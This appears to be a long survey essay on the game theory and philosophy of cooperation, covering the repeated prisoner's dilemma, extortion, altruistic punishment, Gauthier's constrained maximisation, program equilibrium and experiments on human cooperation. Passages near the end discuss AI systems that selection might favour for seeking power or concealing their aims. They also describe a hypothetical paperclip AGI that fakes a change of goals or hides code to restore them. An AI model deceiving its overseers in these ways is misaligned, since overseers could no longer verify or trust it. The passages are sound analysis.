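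Tit for tat shares this problem with every other pure strategy, meaning any strategy that leaves nothing to chance. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) proved this in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*. For example, tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, ties with tit for tat as long as everyone cooperates. But a few suspicious traders might play tit for tat except that they start by defecting. An ordinary tit for tat player falls into an endless exchange of retaliations with a suspicious trader and gets about 24. A tit for two tats player lets the first defection go and gets 27, so tit for two tats spreads. With other rare strategies in the population, a harsher strategy would spread instead. No strategy is the best response to every mixture of rare partners.

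According to *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if players always have some chance of making a mistake and the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible history. If cooperators never make mistakes, those who would retaliate against defection do no better or worse than those who wouldn't. Mistakes break such ties because they sometimes bring every part of a strategy into use. Constant defection and a modified form of tit for tat can both be stable under these conditions, so mistakes don't favour cooperation in particular.

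A strategy is neutrally stable, a weaker condition than evolutionary stability, if a rare mutant can match it but not beat it. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) reports that infinitely many strategies meet this condition when players make no mistakes. But none of them can resist every indirect invasion, in which a mutant with no advantage spreads by chance and makes room for another that could not have invaded alone.

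Constant defection is open to indirect invasion too. Suspicious traders, who defect first and then copy their partner, behave exactly like defectors in a population of defectors, so they can become more common by chance. A trader who cooperates twice before she starts copying her partner gets about 8 from a defector. From a suspicious trader she gets 0 in the first deal and 3 in every later one, a total of 27, because he copies her initial cooperation. Once about a tenth of the population is suspicious, she does better than her neighbours, and cooperation can return.

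García and van Veelen simulated this with populations of 512 and 1,024 players, placing no limit on how complicated a strategy could become. Strategies with higher payoffs left more copies, and copies occasionally mutated. The populations moved repeatedly from cooperation to defection and back. They conclude that more sophisticated strategies would not end these cycles, and that how new strategies arise probably matters more to the level of cooperation. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) similarly found in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* that evolution could settle on either cooperation or defection, depending on factors such as the mutation rate and how much players remembered.

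The range of strategies that a modeller allows also affects the result, which matters because a real population can always produce a kind of cheat that the modeller did not think of. García and Traulsen compared a model containing only tit for tat, unconditional cooperation and constant defection with one containing every strategy that responds to the partner's last move. The smaller model overestimated cooperation, partly because two of its three strategies were cooperative.

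### Extortion

The strategies discussed so far either cooperate with willing partners or exploit them until they retaliate. In 2012 the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson described another, in which a player cooperates just enough to keep her partner cooperating while she takes most of the gains.

On the merchant's payoffs, she could do this by choosing at random, with fixed probabilities that depend on the previous deal. If both cooperated, she cooperates with probability 11/13. If only she cooperated, the probability is 1/2, and if only the roofer did, it is 7/26. After mutual defection she always defects. If they deal for long enough, her average gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 will be three times his, whatever he does. He does best by always cooperating, which gives him about 1.9 per deal and gives her about 3.7. She then gets more than the 3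 she would get from honest dealing, and he still gets more than the 1 he would get by refusing to cooperate.

Extortion works on partners who adjust to it. If the roofer plays tit for tat, the two soon fall into permanent defection and get 1 each. The same happens when two extortioners meet, so everyone in a population of extortioners gets about 1, while a rare unconditional cooperator gets 1.9 from them and spreads. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze argued in 2013 that extortion is evolutionarily unstable for similar reasons. García and van Veelen summarise a similar result from Christian Hilbe and colleagues, that extortioners can help cooperation get started but are never the stable outcome of evolution.

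None of this would discourage a single extortioner. If the roofer needs the work and has no other customers, the extortioner can keep taking the larger share, and it doesn't hurt her that a town full of extortioners would do badly.

### The fine and who pays for it

Tit for tat punishes a defector only by withdrawing cooperation. It cannot punish the merchant, because the roofer has left the country. Somebody else would have to punish the merchant, perhaps by taking something from her.

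A merchant who defaults gains T − R = 2. If she faces a fine f with probability q, she does better to pay her debt when q × f is greater than 2. If the fine is certain, it need only be slightly above 2, but if she has a 2% chance of being fined, it must be above 100. Unlike exclusion from future deals, a fine can deter her even if she never expects to trade again. But it cannot take more than she has, so fines may be unable to deter a poor merchant with a good chance of escaping.

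Punishing a defector usually hurts the punisher too. A baker who confronts a merchant over an unpaid debt loses a morning's work and may make an enemy, while the whole town benefits from her example. Each person would therefore rather somebody else did it. People who pay their own debts but leave punishment to others are a second kind of free rider.

Economists study this with a public goods game. Suppose five people can each put 1 unit into a common pool, which the experimenter triples and divides equally among them. Each unit returns only 0.6 to the person who contributed it, so everyone is tempted to hold back. Each person gains 2 if all contribute and nothing if nobody does. If one person holds back while the others contribute, he gains 2.4 and they gain 1.4 each. If one contributor then pays 1 to fine him 1, his gain falls to 1.4. That is less than the 2 he would have gained by contributing,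 so the fine is large enough to deter him, but the punisher is left with 0.4, the lowest gain in the group.

When everyone contributes, punishers have no one to punish and lose nothing by it, so they do only as well as contributors who would never punish. These non-punishers can spread by chance, just as unconditional cooperators can among tit for tat players, until too few punishers remain to deter anyone from defecting.

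García and Traulsen describe several attempts to model how punishment could evolve anyway. In one, people can stay out of the game and take a modest safe income. Universal defection is worse than staying out, so people leave, and cooperation supported by punishment can start again among those who return. Punishers are the most common type in the long run. In this model, though, only contributors can punish, and they can punish only defectors. When other modellers let everyone punish everyone, cooperation collapsed. It recovered when they assumed that people who stayed out could neither punish nor be punished. Whether punishment supports cooperation therefore depends on who can punish whom.

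### Whether people punish, and whom

Experiments show that many people punish at their own expense, even when they have nothing to gain. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), had 240 students play a public goods game in groups of four. Each student received 20 units a round and could contribute any number of them, and each unit contributed returned 0.4 to every member of the group. The groups changed after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. In half the rounds, students could also spend units to punish others in their group after seeing what they had contributed, and each unit spent took three from the person punished.

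About 84% of the students punished someone at least once, mostly people who had contributed less than average. Punishers could not expect to benefit, since they would never see that person again. Contributions rose when punishment was possible and fell when it was not. In the last round without punishment, more than half of the students contributed nothing, while in the last round with it, about three quarters contributed at least 15 units. Students also reported anger at free riders, which fits the idea that they punished for the sake of punishing.

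The earlier accounting leaves out the satisfaction that people like these get from paying to fine a cheat, whether because they enjoy seeing him suffer or because they mind seeing him get away with it. The merchant should therefore not assume that her neighbours will do nothing merely because they would lose something by acting.

But people sometimes punish cooperators as well as cheats. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter, in *Antisocial punishment across societies* (2008), ran a similar game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities, this time keeping each group together for ten rounds. Besides punishing free riders, some participants punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. The amount of this antisocial punishment varied widely between cities, and it was more common where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weaker. Some of it may have been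 revenge by free riders on the people they suspected of fining them. When punishment was available, average contributions ranged from 18 units out of 20 in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens.

Fines deter the merchant only to the extent that she expects a larger one for defaulting than for paying. If her neighbours are as likely to fine an honest trader as a cheat, the expected fines cancel out and she still gains 2 by defaulting. Punishment helps cooperation only where most of it falls on defectors, and that requires the punishers to share a norm already.

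### Punishment can enforce almost any rule

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992) offered a solution to free riding on punishment. In their model, moralistic people obey a rule, punish anyone who breaks it, and also punish anyone who fails to punish. If a merchant breaks the rule and the baker doesn't punish him, the carter fines the baker, and the carter would be fined himself if he didn't. Each person joins in as long as the fine for not punishing is larger than what they lose by punishing. Once moralistic people are common, a rare person who breaks the rule or fails to punish does worse than they do.

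The argument does not depend on what the rule requires, which explains the words "or anything else" in the paper's title. For instance, a town might require every merchant to burn wool worth 2 each autumn. Anyone who refuses to burn it, or to punish those who refuse, faces a total fine of 5. If punishing costs 1, every merchant burns her wool and is prepared to fine anyone who does not, although everybody would be better off without the custom. Like the folk theorem for repeated games, Boyd and Richerson's result shows that a rule can last without benefiting anyone. Strict enforcement of a norm is therefore weak evidence that the norm is useful.

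Pointless rules may help people to enforce useful ones. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) tested this with artificial agents that learned by trial and error to gather berries in a simulated landscape. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one of the 24 types was poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps later, after which every berry was worth only 1 point. This delay made it very hard for an agent to work out which type had harmed it.

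One set of populations had no rules. In a second set, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it appeared in a different colour to the other agents. A third set had this taboo plus a silly one against eating a harmless berry. Any agent could fire a beam, which made it lose 20 points and its target lose 35. If the target had broken a taboo, the agent that fired also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

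Agents without rules never learned to avoid the poison. Agents with the useful taboo first learned to punish and then, because of the punishment, learned to obey. Populations that also had the silly taboo ate even less poison, and for part of the middle of training they earned more in total, even though they wasted effort on a harmless berry. Some populations with only the useful taboo relapsed into punishing the innocent, but none with both taboos did. Köster and colleagues think the extra rule gave the agents more practice at spotting and punishing offenders.

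They also describe earlier work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), which suggests that enforcing silly, undemanding rules has another benefit, because it gives members frequent chances to see whether their group still enforces rules at all. A newcomer to the merchant's town might wait years to see anyone default on a large debt, but she could see on her first day whether people scold a man for wearing the wrong hat.

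The berry experiment supports only limited conclusions. Punishing an offender was profitable, so the agents never faced the problem of who should enforce a taboo at a loss. The advantage in total earnings also disappeared later in training. The researchers supplied the taboos, so the experiment does not show how a group would acquire them.

The work does give the knave a practical reason for caution. Köster and colleagues mention Latin American communities that add ash to maize when they cook it. Most of the cooks can't say why, except that it is traditional, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, which can be fatal. Someone who dropped every custom he saw no point in might drop that one. This is a reason to find out what a rule does before breaking it, and it does not apply to a merchant who understands what repaying debts is for.

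### What stability offers a single agent

In models of repeated play, a strategy responds to the two parties' past actions, which both can see. Hume's sensible knave, who follows the rules except when breaking them is safe and profitable, responds instead to his private knowledge that nobody will find out. We can use the same arithmetic to work out what happens when he enters the population.

Suppose a trader can cheat unnoticed in one deal out of ten. A knave cheats in that deal and plays tit for tat in the other nine. Over ten deals, he averages 32 against honest tit for tat players, who get 30 from one another, so knaves spread. Once they are common, they still do better than honest players. An honest player gets 27 from a knave, while two knaves average 28.9 against each other, given that their chances to cheat arise independently and occasionally coincide. Knaves eventually replace the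 honest players, and everyone ends up slightly worse off than before.

The result is a population in which people keep nine out of ten promises and punish every breach they see. From outside, it looks like a society with a strong norm of honesty. Selection has preserved both the general rule that Hume's knave wants and his exceptions to it.

More careful checking by honest traders rarely removes all the cheats. In the simultaneous exchange, where the merchant can fill her purse with gravel, suppose the roofer can look inside, but doing so lowers his payoff by 0.05. If he finds gravel, he withholds his work and gets 1 instead of 0, so looking is worthwhile only if more than 5% of purses contain gravel. A cheat gets 5 if the roofer doesn't look and 1 if he does, while an honest merchant gets 3, so cheating is the better choice as long as roofers check fewer than half of the purses. Cheating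 therefore grows when cheats are rare, because roofers stop looking, and shrinks when cheats become common and roofers start looking again. The share of cheats rises and falls around 5% and does not settle at zero.

Biologists find this sort of mixture unsurprising. Maynard Smith and Parker concluded that in contests between evenly placed animals, the stable outcome is likely to be aggression on some occasions and restraint on others. A cooperative norm can therefore persist in a population with a permanent minority of defectors, and the merchant may be one of them.

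Even where honesty leaves more copies than cheating, the merchant may not care. Evolutionary payoffs measure how many copies a strategy leaves, and she may want only a comfortable old age. If she keeps the roofer's money and her business later fails to attract imitators, her strategy dies out after she has benefited from it. The claim that cheating is not evolutionarily stable is about the future of her town. In the terms used earlier, selection can bind people by making them the sort who comply, but it doesn't follow that someone it hasn't shaped this way has any reason to comply.

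A defender of norms can reply that selection may make cheats rare, but it would still leave the careful ones. If traders who cheat tend to go bankrupt, most traders will be honest, many of them because they dislike cheating and not because they have calculated its risks. The Foole and the knave might then be rare, and philosophers who spend their time on them would be worrying about an unusual case. This seems right about clumsy cheats, but selection works on consequences, and a knave who judges risk well enough to avoid getting caught does not go bankrupt.

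Some writers apply the same reasoning to artificial agents, since companies and users keep some systems and abandon others. Waldner (2025), in *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)*, assumes that markets, institutions and rivalry between states will select among AI systems much as nature selects among organisms. He suggests that selection, if left alone, may favour systems that seek power or conceal what they are doing, and that people would have to create conditions in which cooperative systems could compete. García and Traulsen add that anyone who designs an agent to cooperate has to prepare it for differently designed partners whose strategies nobody can list in advance.

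The reply also holds only if the population has some turnover. The merchant's town has many traders, and new ones replace those who fail. An agent with no competitors, which nobody copies or replaces, could break its promises indefinitely without selection acting on it.

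## Choosing to be an agent that others can trust

Selection could fill a town with merchants who are honest without having chosen to be. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a rational agent would choose honesty. He accepted that breaking a promise can benefit the agent, even when everything is counted. But he thought the Foole should consider dispositions rather than single acts, because other people respond to what an agent is disposed to do before she does it. A merchant gets 1 if the roofer expects her to default, and 3 if he expects her to pay and she does. She can get the 5 that tempts her in September only if he has misjudged her.

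Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always does what she expects will serve her best at the time, so she keeps a promise only when she expects to benefit from keeping it. A constrained maximiser is willing to play her part in a joint strategy (a set of actions, one for each party) if it benefits everyone and is close to what they would have agreed to in rational bargaining.

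She doesn't do this with everyone. As Mintoff (1993) explains in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, she estimates how likely her partner is to cooperate, and cooperates if she can then expect more than she would get if everybody defected. She does not compare that expected payoff with what she could get by cheating. In the simultaneous exchange of purse for roof, a constrained merchant therefore cooperates if she thinks there is more than a one-third chance that the roofer is honest, since a one-third chance of 3 is worth the same as the 1 from mutual defection.

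Suppose everyone can see everyone else's disposition. A straightforward maximiser gets 1 from every deal, because nobody will cooperate with her. A constrained maximiser gets 3 from others like herself and 1 from everybody else. She therefore does better than the straightforward maximiser if there is any chance of meeting someone like herself, and equally well if there is none.

### How well people must read one another

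Nobody is that easy to read, so Gauthier called people "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not infallibly. Whether constraint benefits an agent then depends on three numbers. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, m the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and e the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one misjudges them and is exploited. The payoffs are now 1 for exploiting someone, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited.

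A constrained maximiser starts from the 1/3 that mutual defection would give her. She gains another 1/3 when she meets one of her own kind and they recognise each other, and loses 1/3 when a straightforward maximiser exploits her. Her expected payoff is

1/3 + rm/3 − (1 − r)e/3.

A straightforward maximiser also gets at least 1/3, and gains a further 2/3 whenever she exploits someone. Her expected payoff is

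1/3 + 2re/3.

The first is larger when rm − (1 − r)e > 2re, which simplifies to

m/e > 1 + 1/r.

| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | m/e must be greater than | If m is 80%, e must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 7% |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.8% |

If half the population is constrained, constrained agents must be more than three times as likely to recognise one another as to be exploited, and if only a tenth is, more than eleven times as likely. The ratio has to be above 2 even if almost everyone is constrained, because cheats gain so much from each mistake. With the merchant's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the requirement is easier to meet. The ratio must then be above 2.5 if half the population is constrained and above 6.5 if a tenth is.

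Gauthier therefore claimed only that constraint benefits an agent among people who are already reasonably just. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, quotes Gauthier's concession that it would not do so in "a world of Fooles".

Constrained maximisers can also misread each other. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) refines the model to allow for accidental exploitation and discusses what values the measures of translucency can take. A simple example shows why both matter. Suppose everyone judges any partner correctly with the same probability, and constrained maximisers cooperate with whoever they take to be constrained. One of them will sometimes trust another who wrongly distrusts her. On Gauthier's payoffs, constraint is then the better strategy if accuracy exceeds 75% when r is 0.5, and about 92% when r is 0.1.

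Whether people are this perceptive is an empirical question, and Sugden notes that Gauthier answered it with informal speculation. Sugden thinks the argument looks strained here because it combines a theory of perfect reasoners with claims about how actual people behave.

### The good actor

Parfit (2001) objects in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that an agent might do better still by only appearing constrained. Someone who seems trustworthy gets the same offers as someone who is, and can break her promises whenever that benefits her. Gauthier replied that we are too translucent to keep up the pretence, since our real intentions would sometimes show while we were negotiating.

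In the model, the actor gains twice as much from each person she fools as a constrained maximiser gains from each successful deal. She therefore does better if she passes as constrained more than half as often as real constrained maximisers recognise one another. If they recognise one another 80% of the time, she needs to fool people only a little over 40% of the time.

Gauthier's reply may be right about most people, who find it tiring to keep up a pretence in front of neighbours they see every day, but it depends on this human limitation. Being a skilled planner doesn't make an agent translucent, and a cleverer agent might be better at pretending, although cleverer partners might also see through her. Browne concludes that Gauthier fails to show that constraint serves an agent better than what the Foole and the knave recommend. This seems right about a knave who can pretend well, but one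 whom everyone can read has a good reason to change.

The calculation also treats r as fixed. Franssen argues that it therefore applies only when a single agent joins a population whose members follow simple rules, not when everyone is choosing rationally. Mintoff thinks Gauthier is inconsistent, because he lets an agent's decision to cooperate respond to what others will decide but takes their dispositions as given when she chooses her own. If all the newcomers to a town were choosing their dispositions at once, each would have to guess what r would be. If they expected it to be close to zero, they would all choose to be straightforward maximisers, and r would be as low as they expected.

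### A useful disposition and a costly act

Suppose the merchant has become a constrained maximiser, and the roofer has noticed this and mended the roof. In September she can still get 5 by keeping the money. Gauthier holds that paying is still rational, because it expresses a disposition that is rational to have. Parfit accepts that acquiring a disposition can be rational, but denies that this makes acting on it rational.

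In one thought experiment, two men on a desert island can read each other perfectly. The first keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the second his slave. The second protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats, which makes threatening him pointless. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If acting on a rational disposition is always rational, the second man should refuse and let himself be killed.

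Gauthier at first accepted this, but later said that an agent need not stick to a disposition once it is clear that acquiring it made his life worse. Parfit then changed the example so that ignoring threats had once saved the man's life. Acquiring the disposition has now done him more good than harm, even though it is about to kill him, so under Gauthier's revised principle he should still keep the coconut. In this version, a rescue party has also just landed, so giving in would not mean a life of slavery.

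Gauthier could say instead that acting on a disposition is rational only while it is in the agent's interest to have it. The man on the island could then hand over the coconut. But this principle would also release the merchant from paying the roofer. Being trustworthy helps her in May, while the roofer is deciding whether to trust her. In September, unless she is negotiating another deal with someone who can tell whether she is trustworthy, she would do better to lose the disposition long enough to keep the money.

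Parfit grants that talk of commitment is more appealing for promises than for threats. That may be because the roofer has done something for the merchant, and leaving the roofer unpaid seems unfair. But Gauthier can't rely on that unfairness, because he set out to show that keeping agreements is rational even for people who don't care about fairness.

Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle also raises the question of whether the merchant could form the intention to pay at all. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable machine will read your intention, and if you qualify, you will be paid before the time comes to drink. You do not have to drink the toxin to keep the money. By tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink, and since you know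 this tonight, it is hard to see how you can sincerely intend to. The merchant has the same difficulty in May if she knows she will have no reason to pay in September.

There may be indirect ways around this. Parfit describes a man whose children are being threatened by a robber. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so the robber sees that threats are useless. Taking the drug is rational. But while drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and Parfit thinks it absurd to call that rational just because it was rational to take the drug.

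The economist Ken Binmore objected more generally that a prisoner's dilemma leaves no room for the choice Gauthier describes. If the players could commit beforehand, committing would be an extra move and they would be playing a different game. Sugden defends Gauthier against the charge that he contradicts the logic of game theory. On his interpretation, payoffs represent what a player would prefer in decisions that involve no other rational agent, so they do not settle by definition what a rational player does in a game. This shows that Gauthier's conclusion is coherent, but it does not give the merchant a way to commit herself, which Binmore thought was missing.

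### Holding to a plan

One reply is that she can stick to her plan. McClennen (1988) discusses Gauthier's view in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, and McClennen's own account of resolute choice offers a different defense of keeping agreements. A resolute agent carries out the plan she judged best because she has adopted it, even if she would have chosen differently without a plan when the later decision came. An agent who is clear-sighted but not resolute predicts what she will want at each stage and rejects any plan she expects to abandon.

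The clear-sighted merchant ends up with a leaking roof and a payoff of 1, while the resolute merchant gets 3. In Kavka's puzzle, the resolute agent gets the million dollars and a day of illness. She does not need a drug, and she does not have to think that drinking the toxin is good in itself.

An opponent will answer that nothing the merchant does in September can affect whether the roofer mended the roof. A good plan made in May gives her no reason to carry out its last step, unless she cares about finishing what she starts. McClennen's defenders can point out that resolute agents end up better off by their own standards. Both claims are true, and the dispute is over whether reasons apply to whole plans or to each act separately.

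Sugden suggests another way of reasoning that would lead to the same result. Two footballers must quickly choose a direction without talking. If both go left, the chance of a goal is 10%, if both go right it is 11%, and otherwise it is zero. Going right together is obviously best. Yet a player who asks only "What should I do, given what he will do?" gets no answer until he knows what the other will do, and the other is in the same position. The problem disappears if each asks "What should we do?" Sugden calls this team reasoning, and he regards constrained maximisation as a version of it in which the team's aim is whatever its members would have agreed on. The merchant could reason this way too, but unlike the footballers she has a motive not to, because she gains by reasoning about September for herself alone.

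The roofer wants to know whether the merchant will pay. If she keeps to her plans, he can safely deal with her, even if the philosophers who call her irrational are right.

### Programs that can read each other

Mintoff points out that two constrained maximisers may fail to cooperate even if they can read each other. Each will cooperate if she expects the other to, and each knows this about the other, but each may be waiting for the other. Defining a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with constrained maximisers would also be circular. Mintoff reports the philosopher Richmond Campbell's suggestion that constrained maximisers should look for a separate trait, such as being ready to return cooperation when moving second.

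Computer programs can get stuck in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes games whose players are programs that can read and run each other before they move. If each program runs the other to predict its move and then does the opposite, they will probably loop forever without moving. A good program has to be able to play a wide range of others, including a copy of itself.

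Danielson built players of this kind in *Artificial Morality* and entered them in tournaments of games such as the prisoner's dilemma. He wrote an approximate constrained maximiser that cooperates with its copy. He also wrote what he called a reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only if the other player would cooperate in return and would defect if the reciprocal cooperator defected. The two programs do equally well against each other, their own copies and an unconditional defector. But against an unconditional cooperator, on the merchant's payoffs, the constrained maximiser cooperates and gets 3, while the reciprocal cooperator defects and gets 5.

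This is awkward for Gauthier's project, because he tells us to choose the disposition that benefits us most. If a tenth of the town always cooperates and the rest are constrained maximisers or reciprocal cooperators, a reciprocal cooperator averages 3.2 and a constrained maximiser averages 3. A self-interested person would therefore choose to be a reciprocal cooperator, and so take advantage of the people who always cooperate.

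In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed this setting into a theory he called program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that receives the other's code as input and then chooses a move. The simplest cooperative program compares the two codes, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player therefore gains by switching, even though they play only once.

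But this program defects against a program that works the same way if their code differs by a single character. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed a more robust program, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Unlike Mintoff's agents, which wait for each other, two such programs cooperate.

Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P has a proof, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate. The programs can therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any suitable formal system that proves this about a statement also proves the statement itself. So P has a proof, both programs find it, and both cooperate, even if their code is quite different. Bárász and colleagues also described a more prudent program, which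 requires a further proof that its partner would defect against an unconditional defector. Like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, it exploits unconditional cooperators.

For this to work, the code each player shows must be the code that runs, and the player must not be able to change it afterwards. The programs also need enough time to find the proofs, and their behaviour must be regular enough to prove things about. These conditions are hard for any complicated agent to meet, even one whose code is open to inspection. Being able to read each other's code also makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it, because if both players submit programs that always defect, neither gains by switching alone.

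Unlike the merchant, a program does not reconsider in September. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether we should expect a player to carry out an intention that she would gain by ignoring, and suggests that the argument for forming such intentions is more convincing as advice to people designing agents than to the agents playing. A designer can solve Kavka's puzzle by building a machine that drinks the toxin. But a machine that can rewrite itself after collecting the money has the same problem as the merchant, because it can drop its intention once it has been paid.

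### Changing one's own goals

An agent that can rewrite itself might make itself trustworthy by changing what it wants. *Preference's Progress* (1991) discusses this kind of rational self-alteration in connection with Gauthier. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) apply the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, using the example of a machine that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips.

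Such a machine would normally protect its goal. It would judge a switch to wanting thumbtacks by how many paperclips would result, and there would usually be fewer. Miller and colleagues think that, apart from some special cases, it would change its goals only if it expected the change to serve its old goals, it cared how other agents treated it, and those agents could at least partly observe its goals.

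They imagine the machine promising to reward a woman called Alice if she treats it well. Once she has, it has no reason to reward her, and she can foresee this. If it visibly changes itself to hate breaking its word, she can believe the promise, and it may end up with more paperclips than it would have otherwise. The merchant would only need to come to dislike cheating people who had dealt honestly with her enough to lower her payoff from cheating by slightly more than 2. Defaulting on the roofer would then be worth less than 3 to her.

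This avoids Parfit's objection. In September the changed merchant pays because she wants to, so paying serves the goals she has then. It also avoids Kavka's puzzle, since she can foresee in May that she will have a reason to pay. But she has that reason because she is no longer a knave, someone who would gain by breaking the norm.

He would rather pretend to have changed, and Miller and colleagues recognise that a machine would also prefer to pretend. It might change sincerely but hide something in its code that would later restore its old goals. Other agents would look for evidence that is hard to fake, and the machine might rewrite its code more simply so that they could check it. After changing, it would have to search its own code for anything its former self had hidden.

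The ability to change could also weaken older ways of building trust. A machine that ruins its reputation can repair the damage by visibly altering itself. It therefore has less to lose by cheating, and other agents will put less weight on its record. If they know it could make itself honest, they may take its failure to do so as a sign of dishonesty.

Complete honesty also has disadvantages. In another of their examples, a machine must defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves the castle alone if he knows it is strong, destroys it if he knows it is weak, and raids the fields if he can't tell. If the machine is known to lie, he learns nothing from what it says and raids the fields. If it is known to be unable to lie, it will announce a strong castle, so he can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. Suppose the castle is worth 100 and the crops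 are worth 10. The honest machine loses 50 on average, while the liar loses 10.

Changes that make an agent a better bargainer do not always benefit its partners. If two agents must agree how to split $100, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80. If both had this preference, they would fail to agree and get nothing. An agent might also acquire a desire for revenge to deter attacks, or a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail. So the paperclip machine may have the same reason to become stubborn or vindictive as it has to become honest.

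An agent that changes its values several times could also end up working against its original goal. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance by agreeing to value both objects equally. They then meet a powerful machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their new standards, the extra thumbtacks justify agreeing, so the former paperclip maximiser voluntarily comes to hate paperclips. It could have prevented this by refusing in advance any further change that was bad for paperclips, but partners have less reason to trust an agent that would still reject changes for the sake of its old goal.

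Miller and colleagues also argue that if many equally advanced machines competed for survival and could not agree to limit the competition, each would have to give up almost all of its original goals to attract allies. They present this, and the milder changes, as exceptions to a strong form of the orthogonality thesis. These thought experiments work only if other agents can verify the changes. A machine powerful enough not to care how others treated it would have no reason to make these changes.

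### Being predictable and being cooperative

An agent can be predictable without being cooperative. If everyone knows that the merchant never pays her debts, the roofer can ask for the money first. An honest roofer will then mend the roof, and they get 3 each. Her reputation hurts her only when she needs credit, as she does in May, before she has sold her wool. A merchant who pays unpredictably may be harder to deal with than one who never pays.

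An agent that others can read does not always do best by cooperating fully. Suppose the merchant could show the roofer that she decides at random whether to pay, with a 40% chance of paying. If he mends the roof, he can expect 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which is more than the 1 he gets by refusing, so he gains by accepting even though he has read her disposition correctly. She can then expect 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2, which is more than the 3 she would get by always paying. Competition stops her from doing this. If the roofer can work for customers who always pay, he will go to them, and she will have to offer him better odds.

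A merchant whom everyone knows to be generous has the opposite problem. If the roofer is sure she will pay for any roof that looks sound, and he cares only about his own payoff, he will paint over the rotten wood and get 5 while she gets 0. Similarly, someone who will obviously give up anything to avoid a fight invites threats. The merchant is safer if people can see that she pays for sound roofs but not for rotten ones, provided she can tell the difference.

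## Experiments on whether better reasoners cooperate more

A merchant who reasons well but wants only money will pay a roofer she is likely to need again and cheat one she will never see again. Her foresight gives her a reason to be honest only when she expects to deal with someone again. Economists have run relevant experiments on people, and researchers have recently run similar ones on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

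### How people respond to the chance of another round

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, reviewed experiments in which two people play a prisoner's dilemma and a random draw after each round decides whether they play another. The experimenter sets w, the probability of another round. In a 2016 draft, they pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers, a few of them on one-off games. Most participants played several matches, each a complete series of rounds with one partner.

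People responded weakly at first to w, the chance of meeting their partner again, and strongly after some practice. For one set of payoffs, the statistical model fitted to these data predicts that 49% of people will cooperate in the opening round of their first match if w is about 0.1, and 62% if it is about 0.9. By the fifteenth match, the predictions are 20% and 81%.

Even then, many people defected in games where cooperation could have lasted. In the first round of the fifteenth match, 53% cooperated when w was high enough for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium, and 17% when it was not. This is partly because people don't know what their partner will do. With the merchant's payoffs, the minimum w is 0.5 if the partner is certain to follow the Grim Strategy, and 0.6 if the partner is equally likely to follow it or to defect every time. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation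 only where cooperating was the better choice even for someone with considerable doubt about their partner.

### People grouped by intelligence

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested whether intelligence affects how people play games like these. The working paper behind the article, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), gives the full design. University students took a Raven's matrices test, in which they picked the missing piece of a pattern. On a later day, those who had scored above the median played together in one session and the rest played in another. The researchers did not tell the students how the groups were formed. Mutual cooperation paid each player 48 units and mutual defection paid each 25. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. A player who defected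 against a cooperator therefore gained 2 units in that round but could lose 23 in every later round if both players then defected.

With w at 0.75, 66 people took part in high-scoring sessions and 64 in low-scoring ones. The groups began with similar rates of cooperation, but during the session the rate rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring groups and stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring ones.

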